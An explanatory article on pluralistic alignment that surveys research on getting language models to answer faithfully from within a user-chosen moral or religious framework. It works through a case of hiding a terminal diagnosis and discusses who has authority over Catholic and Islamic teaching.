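# Training AI models to reason faithfully within a moral framework the user chooses

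## What it means to answer from within a moral framework

A moral framework, such as act utilitarianism or a school of Islamic law, is a body of principles, values or teachings from which people draw moral conclusions. Someone who asks a language model (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) a moral question may want an answer from within a particular framework, such as what a Kantian would conclude about a lie or what Catholic teaching implies about a medical treatment. A student might want this for an essay, and a believer might want it as guidance in their own religion. Neither is asking for the model's own opinion. Research on giving such answers is part of pluralistic alignment, which studies how one AI system can serve people with different values.

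### Where a model's own leanings come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Much of this writing comes from the internet, and it includes work by utilitarians, Kantians, rabbis and advice columnists. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of example requests and good replies, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which annotators mark which of two responses they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

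The averaging happens in the reward model. Suppose sixty out of a hundred annotators prefer a reply urging a user to forgive her brother, and forty prefer one saying she owes him nothing. The reward model gives each reply a single score and scores the forgiving one higher, so tuning favours it for every user, including those who would have agreed with the forty. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes standard RLHF in much the same way, and warns that even methods designed for diverse annotators can collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

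Pooling annotators' conflicting judgments assumes that the aggregate recovers a true signal. That is sensible when the conflict comes from carelessness, but there may be no single signal when annotators disagree because one is a utilitarian and another a Catholic. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists values alongside expertise, attention and consistency as ways annotators differ, and cites recent attempts to fit separate reward models to individuals or subgroups.

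*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two other procedures. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected responses. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model supplies the feedback in their place. The people who write the principles choose the values instead of averaging them, but there is still only one set. Whether its values were averaged or chosen, the finished model has default values, which are the moral leanings it shows when nobody has requested a framework.

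### Three kinds of pluralism

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three senses in which a model can be pluralistic. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) It has distributional pluralism if its answers occur in the same proportions as in a given population, so that an opinion held by 70% of people appears in 70% of its answers. It has steerable pluralism if it faithfully reflects a given perspective when asked to answer from it.

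Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three tests to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. To test Overton pluralism, the evaluator checks whether the model covers the defensible positions, which might be to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions, or to keep the current access for cars. To test distributional pluralism, the evaluator compares the distribution of the model's answers with the population's, which might be split 50, 30 and 20 per cent. To test steerable pluralism, the evaluator sets a condition, such as giving priority to access for people with limited mobility, and checks whether the response explains and follows it coherently. Passing one test does not mean that a model will pass the others. A model can give many different answers and still miss a position that people hold. It can also change its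 answer whenever a prompt names a group, but base the change only on a stereotype.

Answering within a requested framework requires steerable pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues define formally. Let *M* be the model, *x* the user's input, and *A* a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or cultures. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, for an input *x* and an attribute *a* in *A*, the response *y* = *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*. The definition is relative to *A*, so a model might meet it for utilitarianism and Kantianism but not for Shafi'i law. Someone also has to decide what belongs in *A*, since developers may not want a model to adopt some perspectives, such as hateful ones.

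On this definition, a response is faithful if it is "consistent with, or follows from," the attribute. Following from a framework is a much stronger requirement than being consistent with it. A polite, noncommittal paragraph is almost always consistent with Kantianism but rarely follows from it. A user who wants a Kantian's reasoning needs an answer that meets the stronger requirement, which can be called framework faithfulness. This is the degree to which an answer uses the requested framework's own standards, applies them correctly to the case and rests its conclusion on them.

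Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether alignment training narrows a model's answers. They compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on questions from international opinion surveys, and measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and the public's, where zero means identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 in Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models were small and are now old. The result also applies only to distributional pluralism. A model whose unprompted answers are narrowly distributed may still argue a Kantian's case well on request. In 2024 the team thought prompting might give models some steerability and called for more evaluation.

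### Why naming a framework makes an answer checkable

People disagree about whether it is right to steal food to feed orphans, but most readers would agree that the right to life and wellbeing supports the theft, whatever they think of stealing. The scenario comes from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset with 31,000 scenarios and 218,000 pairings of a scenario with a moral perspective. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used the dataset to test steerable models, which had to choose for each pairing whether the perspective supports the act, opposes it or does neither.

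Naming a moral framework changes the question from what is right to what follows from the framework's premises. People who reject those premises can still check the inference, just as an atheist can check a summary of canon law. Naming the framework also gives developers something definite to reward in training. Sorensen and colleagues note that a hard moral quandary may have only one faithful answer under a particular ethical framework, whereas asking a model to answer for a population does not resolve the disagreements within it.

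The two kinds of request also differ in what counts as evidence of success. Wu and Bodhwani want every claim of pluralism to state whose judgments define success. A survey can supply those judgments for a country or an age group, but a survey of Kantians would not settle what Kant's principle forbids. The standard for a moral framework comes from its texts and arguments, and for a living religion also from whoever has the authority to interpret them.

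### Five ethical theories

Five theories from Western philosophy recur in tests of language models. They are the ones defined in MoReBench, a benchmark of expert-written moral dilemmas on which Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, drew for their experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* and its companion entries *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, *Virtue Ethics* (2003), *Contractualism* and *Contractarianism* supply the substance of these short accounts:

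- An act utilitarian holds that an act is right if and only if it produces more net good, summed over everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. Promises and lies matter only through their effects, so that what makes a broken promise wrong is the harm that follows.
- A Kantian holds that reason binds every rational agent to one unconditional principle, the categorical imperative, whatever the agent happens to want. In one formulation it requires us to treat persons always as ends in themselves and never merely as means.
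- A virtue ethicist takes traits of character such as honesty and compassion as basic, and does not derive them from duties or good consequences. Acting well also takes practical wisdom, the ability to see which features of a situation matter most.
- A contractualist, following T. M. Scanlon, calls an act wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Individuals' objections count one by one, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave one.
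- A contractarian, following Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier, sees moral norms as terms that self-interested people would accept because each gains from cooperation. The starting point is mutual advantage, where the contractualist starts from the equal moral status of persons.

Accounts this short leave many questions open. The encyclopedia lists eleven separate claims within classic utilitarianism. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can reject some and still be recognisably utilitarian. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of desires instead of pleasure. *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that rule utilitarians look at the effects of types of action, such as stealing, instead of single acts. A request for "the utilitarian answer" may therefore have several correct replies unless it specifies a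 version of utilitarianism.

### A family asks a doctor to hide a diagnosis

A doctor has a patient with terminal cancer. The patient's family asks the doctor not to tell her, because they fear the news will take away her hope. The doctor can conceal the diagnosis, tell her outright, or ask her how much she wants to know.

The case is ordinary. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, the source of moral conflict that physicians reported most often was withholding information at a family's request. One caregiver interviewed for *Exploration of clinical ethics consultation in Uganda* talked to the doctors in English because the patient could not understand it. Doctors themselves once thought it acceptable to withhold a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient distress. According to *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty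 with their patients?*, they became more open gradually over the later twentieth century, particularly in the West. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* now advises doctors to tell families who ask them to withhold information, respectfully, that they will not lie to the patient, and to ask the patient whether she wants the information herself or prefers that relatives receive it.

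An act utilitarian adds up the effects of each option on everyone. Telling her causes distress but lets her use her remaining time as she would choose. Concealment avoids the distress unless she finds out, and leaves the family with a secret to keep. If, to use invented numbers, telling her has a net value of −4, her discovering the deceit −15, and the family's burden −2, then concealment is worth −(15*p* + 2), where *p* is the probability of discovery. Concealment is then better than telling her only if *p* is below 2/15, or about 13%. The answer therefore depends on facts that are hard to establish. *Disclosing the Truth*, a review, found no clear answer on whether a bad diagnosis or unanswered doubt is more stressful. There is some evidence about *p*. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, relatives in China said that plausible explanations for new treatments became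 harder to find as the cancer progressed. Asking her first appeals to a utilitarian because her reply is evidence about how she would take the news, but the utilitarian also has to count the distress the question itself might cause.

A Kantian would begin with the patient's autonomy rather than with *p*. *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea that humanity is an end in itself to humanity's potential for freedom. Deceiving the patient, however kindly meant, takes decisions about the end of her life out of her hands, which rules out lying to her even if she would never discover it. Of the two remaining options, a Kantian would probably choose to ask her, because that leaves the choice with her. A stricter Kantian might insist on telling her, because she cannot govern the rest of her life without knowing how much of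 it is left.

A virtue ethicist considers what an honest, compassionate and practically wise doctor would do. This kind of honesty allows for tact, and it gives the doctor a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason not to lie. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with practical wisdom do not try to do someone good by hiding a hurtful truth that she really needs to know. The doctor has to find out whether this patient needs to know, and a gentle question is a good way to do that.

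Religious frameworks have their own grounds for deciding what to tell a dying patient. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* uses the maqasid al-shariah, the purposes of Islamic law, to defend a presumption in favour of telling the truth. The family's belief that silence is best does not override that presumption, but a risk that stress would worsen another illness can justify delay.

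### Verdict, reasons and endorsement

The utilitarian, the Kantian and the virtue ethicist can all end up recommending that the doctor ask, so the recommendation alone is very little evidence that a model asked for the utilitarian view has reasoned as a utilitarian. Xu and Sun give a smaller example. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deceit treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare, but they disagree when a lie would save a life. Xu and Sun so graded answers on whether they applied a framework, and gave no credit for naming it or agreeing with its verdict.

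An answer presented as utilitarian might say that the doctor should ask the patient because she has a right to decide. The conclusion is defensible, but the reason comes from a different moral theory. The difference matters when the facts change. If concealment became nearly impossible to discover, a utilitarian calculation might favour it, but the argument from her right to decide would not change. Another answer might correctly judge by everyone's welfare but leave out the family's burden, and so reach the wrong conclusion. That failure is more tolerable because a reader can add the burden to the calculation.

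Endorsement is separate from both. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "detached statements" for statements about what someone ought to do from a point of view the speaker need not share. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses two of his examples. In one, an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his religion's law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that this is not what the friend thinks he really ought to do. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend that a dish contains meat and so should be avoided. Both speakers are sincere, and their advice is useful.

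McBride thinks the adviser is committed to the claim that you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you do this. The "ought" covers the whole conditional, so you can comply either by doing the act or by giving up the intention. He rejects the alternative reading, "if you intend to follow Orthodox law, then you ought to do this," because it would let anyone who formed the intention derive a real obligation from it, and intending something cannot by itself make it right. On McBride's reading, if a model tells a doctor that an act utilitarian would conceal the diagnosis, the doctor can still conclude that act utilitarianism is mistaken. McBride applies the same form to someone who intends to be a serial killer. The norm against murder dominates in that case, so dropping the intention is the only acceptable way to comply. Detached advice therefore doesn't commit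 an adviser to endorsing a framework, but this doesn't show that every framework is fit to advise from.

The truth of a detached statement depends partly on descriptive fact, in this case what Rabbinical law requires, so a non-believer can get it right. McBride adds that finding out what the law requires may take difficult interpretation, which may itself involve moral judgment.

Some legal philosophers criticize Raz's account, but the practice it describes is familiar, and it raises a practical problem for language models. "You ought to" can express either a detached or a committed statement. The two friends know which is meant because they know each other, but a relative who reads a chatbot's answer pasted into an email doesn't have that context. The wording of the answer therefore has to make clear that the conclusion is an act utilitarian's.

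## How a framework is described to a model

A user can describe a moral framework with a single word or a set of source texts, and the form of the request determines how much the model has to fill in from its training. For example, a user may type just "be a utilitarian", but the model can present its conclusion as an act utilitarian's only if it can infer that the user meant act utilitarianism.

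### Names, single values and demographic labels

The shortest way to describe a framework to a model is to name it. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) added one line to its prompts, telling the model to use a consequentialist, deontological or virtue ethics framework to make its decision. Given only a name, the model has to pick a version of the theory, recall what it says and decide which facts matter under it. The word "utilitarian", for example, doesn't specify which kind of utility to count. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) graded answers separately on four kinds, including long-term and qualitative utility. GPT-5's answers scored 90 out of 100 on one kind and 76 on another, so how utilitarian they look depends on which kind the user meant.

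A user may instead name a single value, such as benevolence. A single value is less than a framework because it includes no rule for conflicts with other values, so the model has to supply the trade-offs. The model may also bring in values the user didn't mention. When *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o towards benevolence, the model's benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. Steering towards universalism (concern for all people and for nature) worked better, raising the universalism score by 0.66, but it also raised the security score by 0.59.

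Given a demographic label, such as "a retired woman from Texas", the model has to guess someone's values from the groups she belongs to. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, treat attributes like age and ethnicity as proxies for cultural perspectives rather than direct representations of values. The broader the label, the more the model has to rely on stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues noted this risk for any attribute defined too broadly.

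### Definitions and examples

A definition settles which version of a framework the model uses, but a bad one can replace the theory with something else. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gave AI agents a "deontological" instruction to adhere strictly to established rules, policies and procedures, regardless of outcomes. Kant's principle concerns what reason requires, which may differ from an institution's policies. If a hospital had a policy of lying to dying patients whenever their families asked, an agent with this instruction would have to lie, while a Kantian would refuse. The agent would misrepresent Kant even though it followed its definition. It therefore matters who writes the definition, especially for a living religion.

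Developers can add worked examples to the description of a framework. The prompt template in *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) contains the name of a value, an instruction to reinforce or suppress it, a short definition, some associated behaviours and a series of examples. Each example describes a situation and a possible action, and records the decision whether to take it. The examples can show how a value applies in cases that the definition doesn't mention, but they contain no reasons. The lack of reasons would be a serious gap in the description of a moral theory, since a utilitarian and a Kantian might make the same decision in every example.

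### Ranked principles and the 2023 experiment

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should make models that can reason from whatever "ethical policy" an application or its user supplies, rather than build one set of values into them. They formally define a policy as a partial order on a set of moral principles, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The prompt combines a task, a policy and a case. An answer is ethically consistent if it validly resolves the case under the policy.

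"Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment" uses policies written at three levels of abstraction. One of its dilemmas concerns Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be first author because it would help her get into a PhD programme.

- A level 2 policy ranks bare principles, such as kindness over honesty.
- A level 1 policy says what the principles apply to, such as kindness towards a fellow human being over professional integrity.
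- A level 0 policy names the people and the facts, so that Monica should be generous to Aisha rather than prioritise her own scientific integrity.

In the other dilemmas, Heinz can steal a drug to save his dying wife, Rajesh can rent a home in a vegetarian neighbourhood and secretly eat meat there, and Timmy must choose between fixing a security bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. For each dilemma, the team wrote policies in the style of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism at all three levels, and paired each policy with its reverse. That made 18 policies per dilemma and 72 in all. Five OpenAI models answered "should", "shouldn't" or "can't decide" under every policy, six times each, with the options in a different order each time. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the team's own, averaged over the three styles of policy.

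| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85 | 86 | 63 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90 | 85 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | 68 | 73 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 96 | 88 |

GPT-3 scored close to chance and seldom changed the answer it gave without a policy. The other four models averaged about 85% at levels 0 and 1 and 72% at level 2. Scores fell most for consequentialist policies, where text-davinci-002 dropped from 85% at level 1 to 44% at level 2. Naming the people involved gave no clear advantage over level 1, which Rao and colleagues suggested may be the ideal level. I would give little weight to the level 0 scores, because a level 0 policy nearly states the verdict.

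GPT-4 made no mistakes on three of the dilemmas but scored 73% on Rajesh's, the only one that sets a community's values against an individual's. It advised Rajesh to take the room even when told that he puts compassion for his neighbours' beliefs above justice.

All five models are now obsolete, and four dilemmas are a small sample. The team also wrote the answers it counted as correct, and the five people it recruited to check them each agreed with only 45 to 51 of the 72. But part of the drop at level 2 would remain even with better models, because an abstract ranking contains less information. "Honesty over kindness" doesn't specify whether a small gain in honesty justifies a lot of unkindness. Numerical weights are one way to specify how much each value counts.

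### Source texts

A developer can also supply a tradition's own texts. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant of this kind that may assert only what is in its collection. This restriction is meant to stop the model inventing hadiths, which are reports of the Prophet's words or deeds. *FARSIQA* (2025), another Islamic question-answering system, instructs its model to answer only from the retrieved evidence and to cite a source for each piece of information.

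The model still has to interpret the passages, apply them to cases their authors never considered, and judge how much authority each one has. Authority is easy to misjudge because a search retrieves passages for their relevance to the question, not their standing among scholars. *Ansari* counts presenting a minority opinion as the mainstream view as a substantive error, even when the answer sounds right. A collection made up mainly of one school's books would make that error likely. There seems to be no published test that gives a model the same cases with a framework's name, with its definition and with its texts, so it is unclear how much the texts improve the reasoning.

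### Value profiles

A value profile describes one person's values in ordinary prose, so it can cover the many people whose moral views don't have a name. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used one language model to write each profile from a person's past ratings, such as judgments of whether an act is moral. They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. For the act of choosing not to get a vaccine, the second model assigned a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good first.

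Past ratings predicted new ones best. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic details helped little, except on a survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor.

People can read their own profiles and correct them. They may need to because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and the model may pick one arbitrarily. For example, someone who rates assisted dying as wrong might believe that life is sacred, or might worry that relatives will pressure elderly people into it. These beliefs lead to different answers about a patient whom nobody is pressuring.

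### Whether a fuller description works better

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of prompting a model to emphasise a value, to compare with their main work on steering a model's internal activations. They asked a small Llama model 50 questions about climate, each time telling it to emphasise one of four values. A second language model compared each reply with one written without the instruction. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the prompted reply put more emphasis on the requested value, minus the average percentage for the other three values. Naming the value scored 13 points, adding a description scored 22, and assigning a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, scored 29. These scores measure emphasis, not faithfulness, so a reply that mentions justice in every paragraph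 would score well even if its argument were poor.

More detail can also get in the way. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, took 152 profiles from a survey of Americans, each scoring a person on 19 values, and had Llama 3.1 8B give advice in situations where values conflict. They measured how closely the priorities in the advice matched the person's own, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

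- 0.131 with no information about the person
- 0.133 with demographic details
- 0.292 with the full value profile
- 0.372 with definitions of only the two most relevant values, plus a note of relevant values the person ranks low

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the same order. The improvement was less obvious to human readers, who rated the two targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in advice written with a profile than in advice written without one.

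This method may not carry over to moral theories. A classifier with no information about the person first identified the values each situation raised, and the profile only adjusted their importance. But a large part of a moral theory is its account of what is relevant. A utilitarian counts the burden of a secret on the patient's family, while a Kantian may give it no weight in deciding whether to lie. A classifier that trimmed the theory before the model received it could remove what makes the theory distinctive.

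Whether a name or examples produce more consistent responses across models also depends on the theory. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, told 12 models either that they strongly endorsed (or rejected) a moral value, or that they had given certain answers to a moral questionnaire. They then gave the models a political test and measured how consistently the models shifted in the same direction, with 1 meaning that all of them did. For utilitarianism, agreement was 0.22 with the name and 0.75 with the questionnaire answers, so the models seem to have interpreted the name alone in quite different ways. But for deontology and all five other values tested, including care and loyalty, the name produced more agreement than the questionnaire. A political test only indirectly measures how models understand a moral theory, and all 12 could agree with each other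 while misunderstanding utilitarianism.

### One patient, several utilitarians

The case in which a family wants the doctor to hide a patient's terminal diagnosis from her shows how much difference a definition can make. We use the same invented values as before: −4 for telling her, −15 if she discovers the deceit, and −2 for the family's burden of secrecy. We assume a 10% chance of discovery and, to keep the sums short, leave out the option of asking her what she wants to know.

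A model told to "be a utilitarian" might add up the effects on the patient and her family, the only people the case mentions besides the doctor. Concealment then comes to −(15 × 0.1 + 2) = −3.5, which is better than −4, so the doctor should conceal.

Now suppose the user's definition counts everyone affected, including other patients, who would trust their own doctors less if the deceit came out. If that loss totals 10 and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected value of concealment falls to −4.5, so the doctor should tell her.

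The recommendation also depends on the period over which the model counts consequences. Suppose that 1.5 points of the family's burden, and all of the other patients' loss of trust, would come after the patient's death. A model that stopped counting when she died would value concealment at −2 and recommend it again. Utilitarians have no obvious reason to stop there, but a model that treats the case as a question about her care might stop there without mentioning it.

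A rule utilitarian compares general practices instead. If doctors regularly hid terminal diagnoses at families' request, patients would find out about the practice, and good news would no longer reassure anyone. So a rule utilitarian would probably reject concealment even if this patient would almost certainly never learn the truth.

A fuller definition can still be short: "Judge this single act, not a general rule. Count everyone's welfare equally, including other patients', for as long as the effects last." Even this leaves welfare undefined. If welfare means getting what one wants, and the patient wants the truth, concealment harms her even if she never discovers it. The definition also doesn't supply facts such as the chance of discovery. On these numbers, concealment is better only if that chance is below 8%, and a useful answer would give this threshold so the doctor can use her own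 estimate.

### When the framework leaves the question open

Sometimes a framework doesn't settle a case. A policy of honesty over kindness forbids a doctor to lie, but it leaves open whether she must volunteer a diagnosis the patient hasn't asked about. Rao and colleagues hold that when a policy is underspecified, the model should say that it can't reach a concrete resolution, or ask for more detail about the user's moral stance.

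None of the experiment's 72 correct answers was "can't decide", so models got no credit for giving that answer. One level 2 policy for Rajesh says that the benefits obtained by all people should be equally maximised. According to the answer key, he should then refuse the room, but that doesn't clearly follow from the policy. GPT-4 scored 33% on this policy and its counterpart. Some of the models' apparent weakness at level 2 may come from the answer key giving definite answers that the policies don't support.

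In other cases the framework's adherents disagree. Kantians might disagree about whether the doctor should tell the patient or ask her first. A faithful answer to "what would a Kantian do?" gives both views and explains how they differ. *FARSIQA* instructs its model to present differing views on disputed religious questions neutrally. That avoids taking sides, but unless the answer also includes how widely scholars hold each view, a reader may think a fringe opinion has as much support as the mainstream one.

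A model can also claim disagreement where there is none. If the user has specified act utilitarianism, defined welfare and supplied the probabilities, the answer can be calculated, and replying "utilitarians disagree about this" is an evasion. Testing whether models distinguish such cases from open ones would require pairs of nearly identical requests, only one of which specifies enough to determine the answer.

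## Who decides what a tradition teaches

Someone who asks what Catholic teaching implies about the contraceptive pill assumes that the tradition has a settled view and that the model can identify it. That view could be taken from the tradition's officials, its recognised scholars, its canonical texts or its ordinary adherents. If nobody chooses among these sources, the developer does so by default, because the model will rely on whatever its training texts and annotators associated with the word "Catholic". The choice often makes no difference, but on contraception Church officials and many ordinary Catholics give opposite answers.

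### Catholic teaching and Catholic opinion on contraception

The Catholic Church objects to contraception, including condoms, hormonal pills and sterilisation, but accepts married couples spacing their children by abstaining on fertile days. *Shocking Survey Shows Most U.S. Catholics Reject Church Teaching on Sexuality, Priesthood* (Gomes, 2025) traces the ban to *Humanae Vitae*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) by Paul VI. The piece is hostile to Catholics who reject the teaching.

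Most American Catholics want the rule changed. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,787 of them in February 2025 for *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025). The table shows the percentage who said the church should allow each practice.

| Practice | All Catholics | Attend Mass weekly | Attend less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using birth control | 84 | 72 | 90 |
| Using IVF to get pregnant | 83 | 71 | 88 |
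| Women becoming deacons | 68 | 54 | 74 |
| Priests getting married | 63 | 49 | 69 |

The Washington Times (2024) reported on an earlier Pew survey in which most Catholics in the United States and six Latin American countries wanted the church to allow birth control. Support was highest in Argentina, at 86%.

These survey results don't contradict the official teaching, because Pew asked what the church *should* allow, and a Catholic can describe the rule accurately while wanting it changed. The 84% figure helps answer "What do American Catholics think of the ban?", which calls for distributional pluralism, but not "What does Catholic teaching imply?", which calls for steerable pluralism. A model that blends the two questions might reply that Catholicism leaves contraception to the couple's conscience, which misstates the teaching and doesn't tell the user how many Catholics disagree with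 it.

Anyone who defines a tradition by survey also has to decide who counts as an adherent. On contraception, the majority view is the same among all US Catholics as among those who attend Mass weekly. But 59% of all US Catholics say the church should ordain women as priests, compared with 41% of weekly attenders, so the "Catholic view" depends on whether you count people who attend less often. A definition based on surveys would also change from year to year. Support for women priests fell from 64% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though the doctrine did not change.

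Still, a model would be wrong to treat the dissenters as outsiders. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), 78% had a favourable opinion of the pope. If that figure and the 84% who want birth control allowed held at the same time, at least 62% of US Catholics would be in both groups. Some dissenting theologians appeal to the *sensus fidelium*, the sense of the faith that believers share, though the church distinguishes this from majority opinion. A user who requests "a Catholic argument for allowing contraception" is therefore asking for an argument that exists, though within a different framework from the one the church's teaching office sets out.

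### One church, several schools, no governing body

A centralised church has an office that can settle what it teaches, so a model should find the current document with the highest authority. Even this takes some expertise, because a model that treated every Vatican rule as equally fixed would get priestly celibacy wrong. Pew notes that celibacy is technically a "discipline" and not a doctrine, and that the church already has some married priests.

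Sunni Islam has no equivalent office. Its four main schools of law each have their own method and can read the same evidence differently. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once prayed this way for Najashi. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet's, so they do not prescribe the prayer for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it, citing two authentic hadiths and arguing that a claim of special privilege needs evidence. A model asked for "the Islamic ruling" on this prayer should ask which school the user follows, or give each school's position under its own name. Judaism needs similar care because Orthodox, Conservative and Reform rabbis disagree about particular rulings and about how far the law is binding.

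A ruling in this sense is a school's established position. A fatwa is a scholar's answer to a particular question, and it can take account of the questioner's circumstances. Atif and colleagues restricted their dataset to rulings, which are much easier to look up.

No council or official can rule on what a philosophical theory teaches. Kant wrote in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, but many later Kantians think his own principles permit the lie. A model therefore has to say whether it is reporting Kant or a later reading, and the only way to check a later reading is to test its argument. Specialists can review the answer, but a developer who recruits them all from one side of a dispute will get that side's version of the theory.

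In all three cases, somebody still has to choose the reference works. Atif and colleagues used a single encyclopedia of Islamic law from Kuwait, had GPT-4o turn its rulings into questions and answers, and had native Arabic speakers check the results. For *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) started with 60 foundational books and kept 38, from seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. Ten of the books are Hanafi and two are Zahiri, partly because more Hanafi works exist in digital form. One law professor read all 38 and wrote the benchmark's 271 questions and answers. The team acknowledges the imbalance and denies that it reflects the schools' importance, but a chatbot that drew on the same books would have the same imbalance.

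### What religious bodies have said about AI and rulings

Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), an Indonesian Muslim organisation founded in 1926, took an early position on using AI for religious guidance. At a conference that *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, an article from the Indonesian news agency ANTARA, dates to 18–20 September 2023, its scholars decided that Muslims may put religious questions to an AI, but that it is haram (forbidden) to adopt the answers as guidance for practice. According to ANTARA, the commission's chair said that nobody can yet guarantee that the answers are true, and that non-Muslims build the systems, which introduces bias. The conference recommended that NU build its own AI and take the content from people with the authority to issue fatwas.

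How long the prohibition lasts may depend on the reason for it. Better models could resolve the objection about accuracy. But Najib's *SOUL.md*, a draft set of instructions for AI systems in the NU tradition, adds that an AI lacks the qualifications of a mufti (a jurist who issues fatwas), including *taqwa*, or consciousness of God. Improving a model's accuracy would not give it *taqwa*. Ma'ruf Amin, then Indonesia's vice president, made a similar argument in VOI's *AI's Sophistication Cannot Change The Role Of Ulama In Issuing Fatwa* (2024). He said that AI is "just a tool" and that a fatwa has to come from someone authorised to give it.

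Two 2025 documents from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, do not require qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters, although Elmahjub and colleagues write that the Academy requires this. The page they cite, the Academy's *Second Day of Fiqh Academy's 26th Session Explores New Frontiers* (2025), records a discussion of AI's benefits and harms. The decision that followed, *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention fatwas. It permits developing and using AI by default, subject to six conditions, including a lawful purpose, respect for religions, and honesty and transparency.

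The secretary general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy warns in *Academy News Issue N60* (2025) against individual fatwas on contemporary issues and against importing fatwas from foreign contexts, because a fatwa should come from the place where people will use it. A chatbot that gives the same answer in Oslo and Jakarta is hard to reconcile with this advice.

In Malaysia, muftis and state committees issue fatwas, which become binding once the state's ruler consents and the government gazettes them. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* accepts AI as support for this work but not as a replacement for the mufti. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Malaysian scholars recommend that an AI system either specify which legal tradition it follows or present answers from several. They also cite Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a fatwa-issuing body,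 which warns that AI cannot tell true content from false, and Iranian clerical leaders, who warn that robots can't replace senior clerics. The news article cited for the Iranian warning has a headline about clerics who hope to issue fatwas more efficiently with AI, so the two attitudes evidently coexist.

The Vatican's recent statements are mostly about how people should develop and govern AI. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reports the Holy See's call for international cooperation, made while debate continued over the pope's new encyclical. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* covers his advice to researchers. Giving such guidance is different from certifying that a particular chatbot gets doctrine right.

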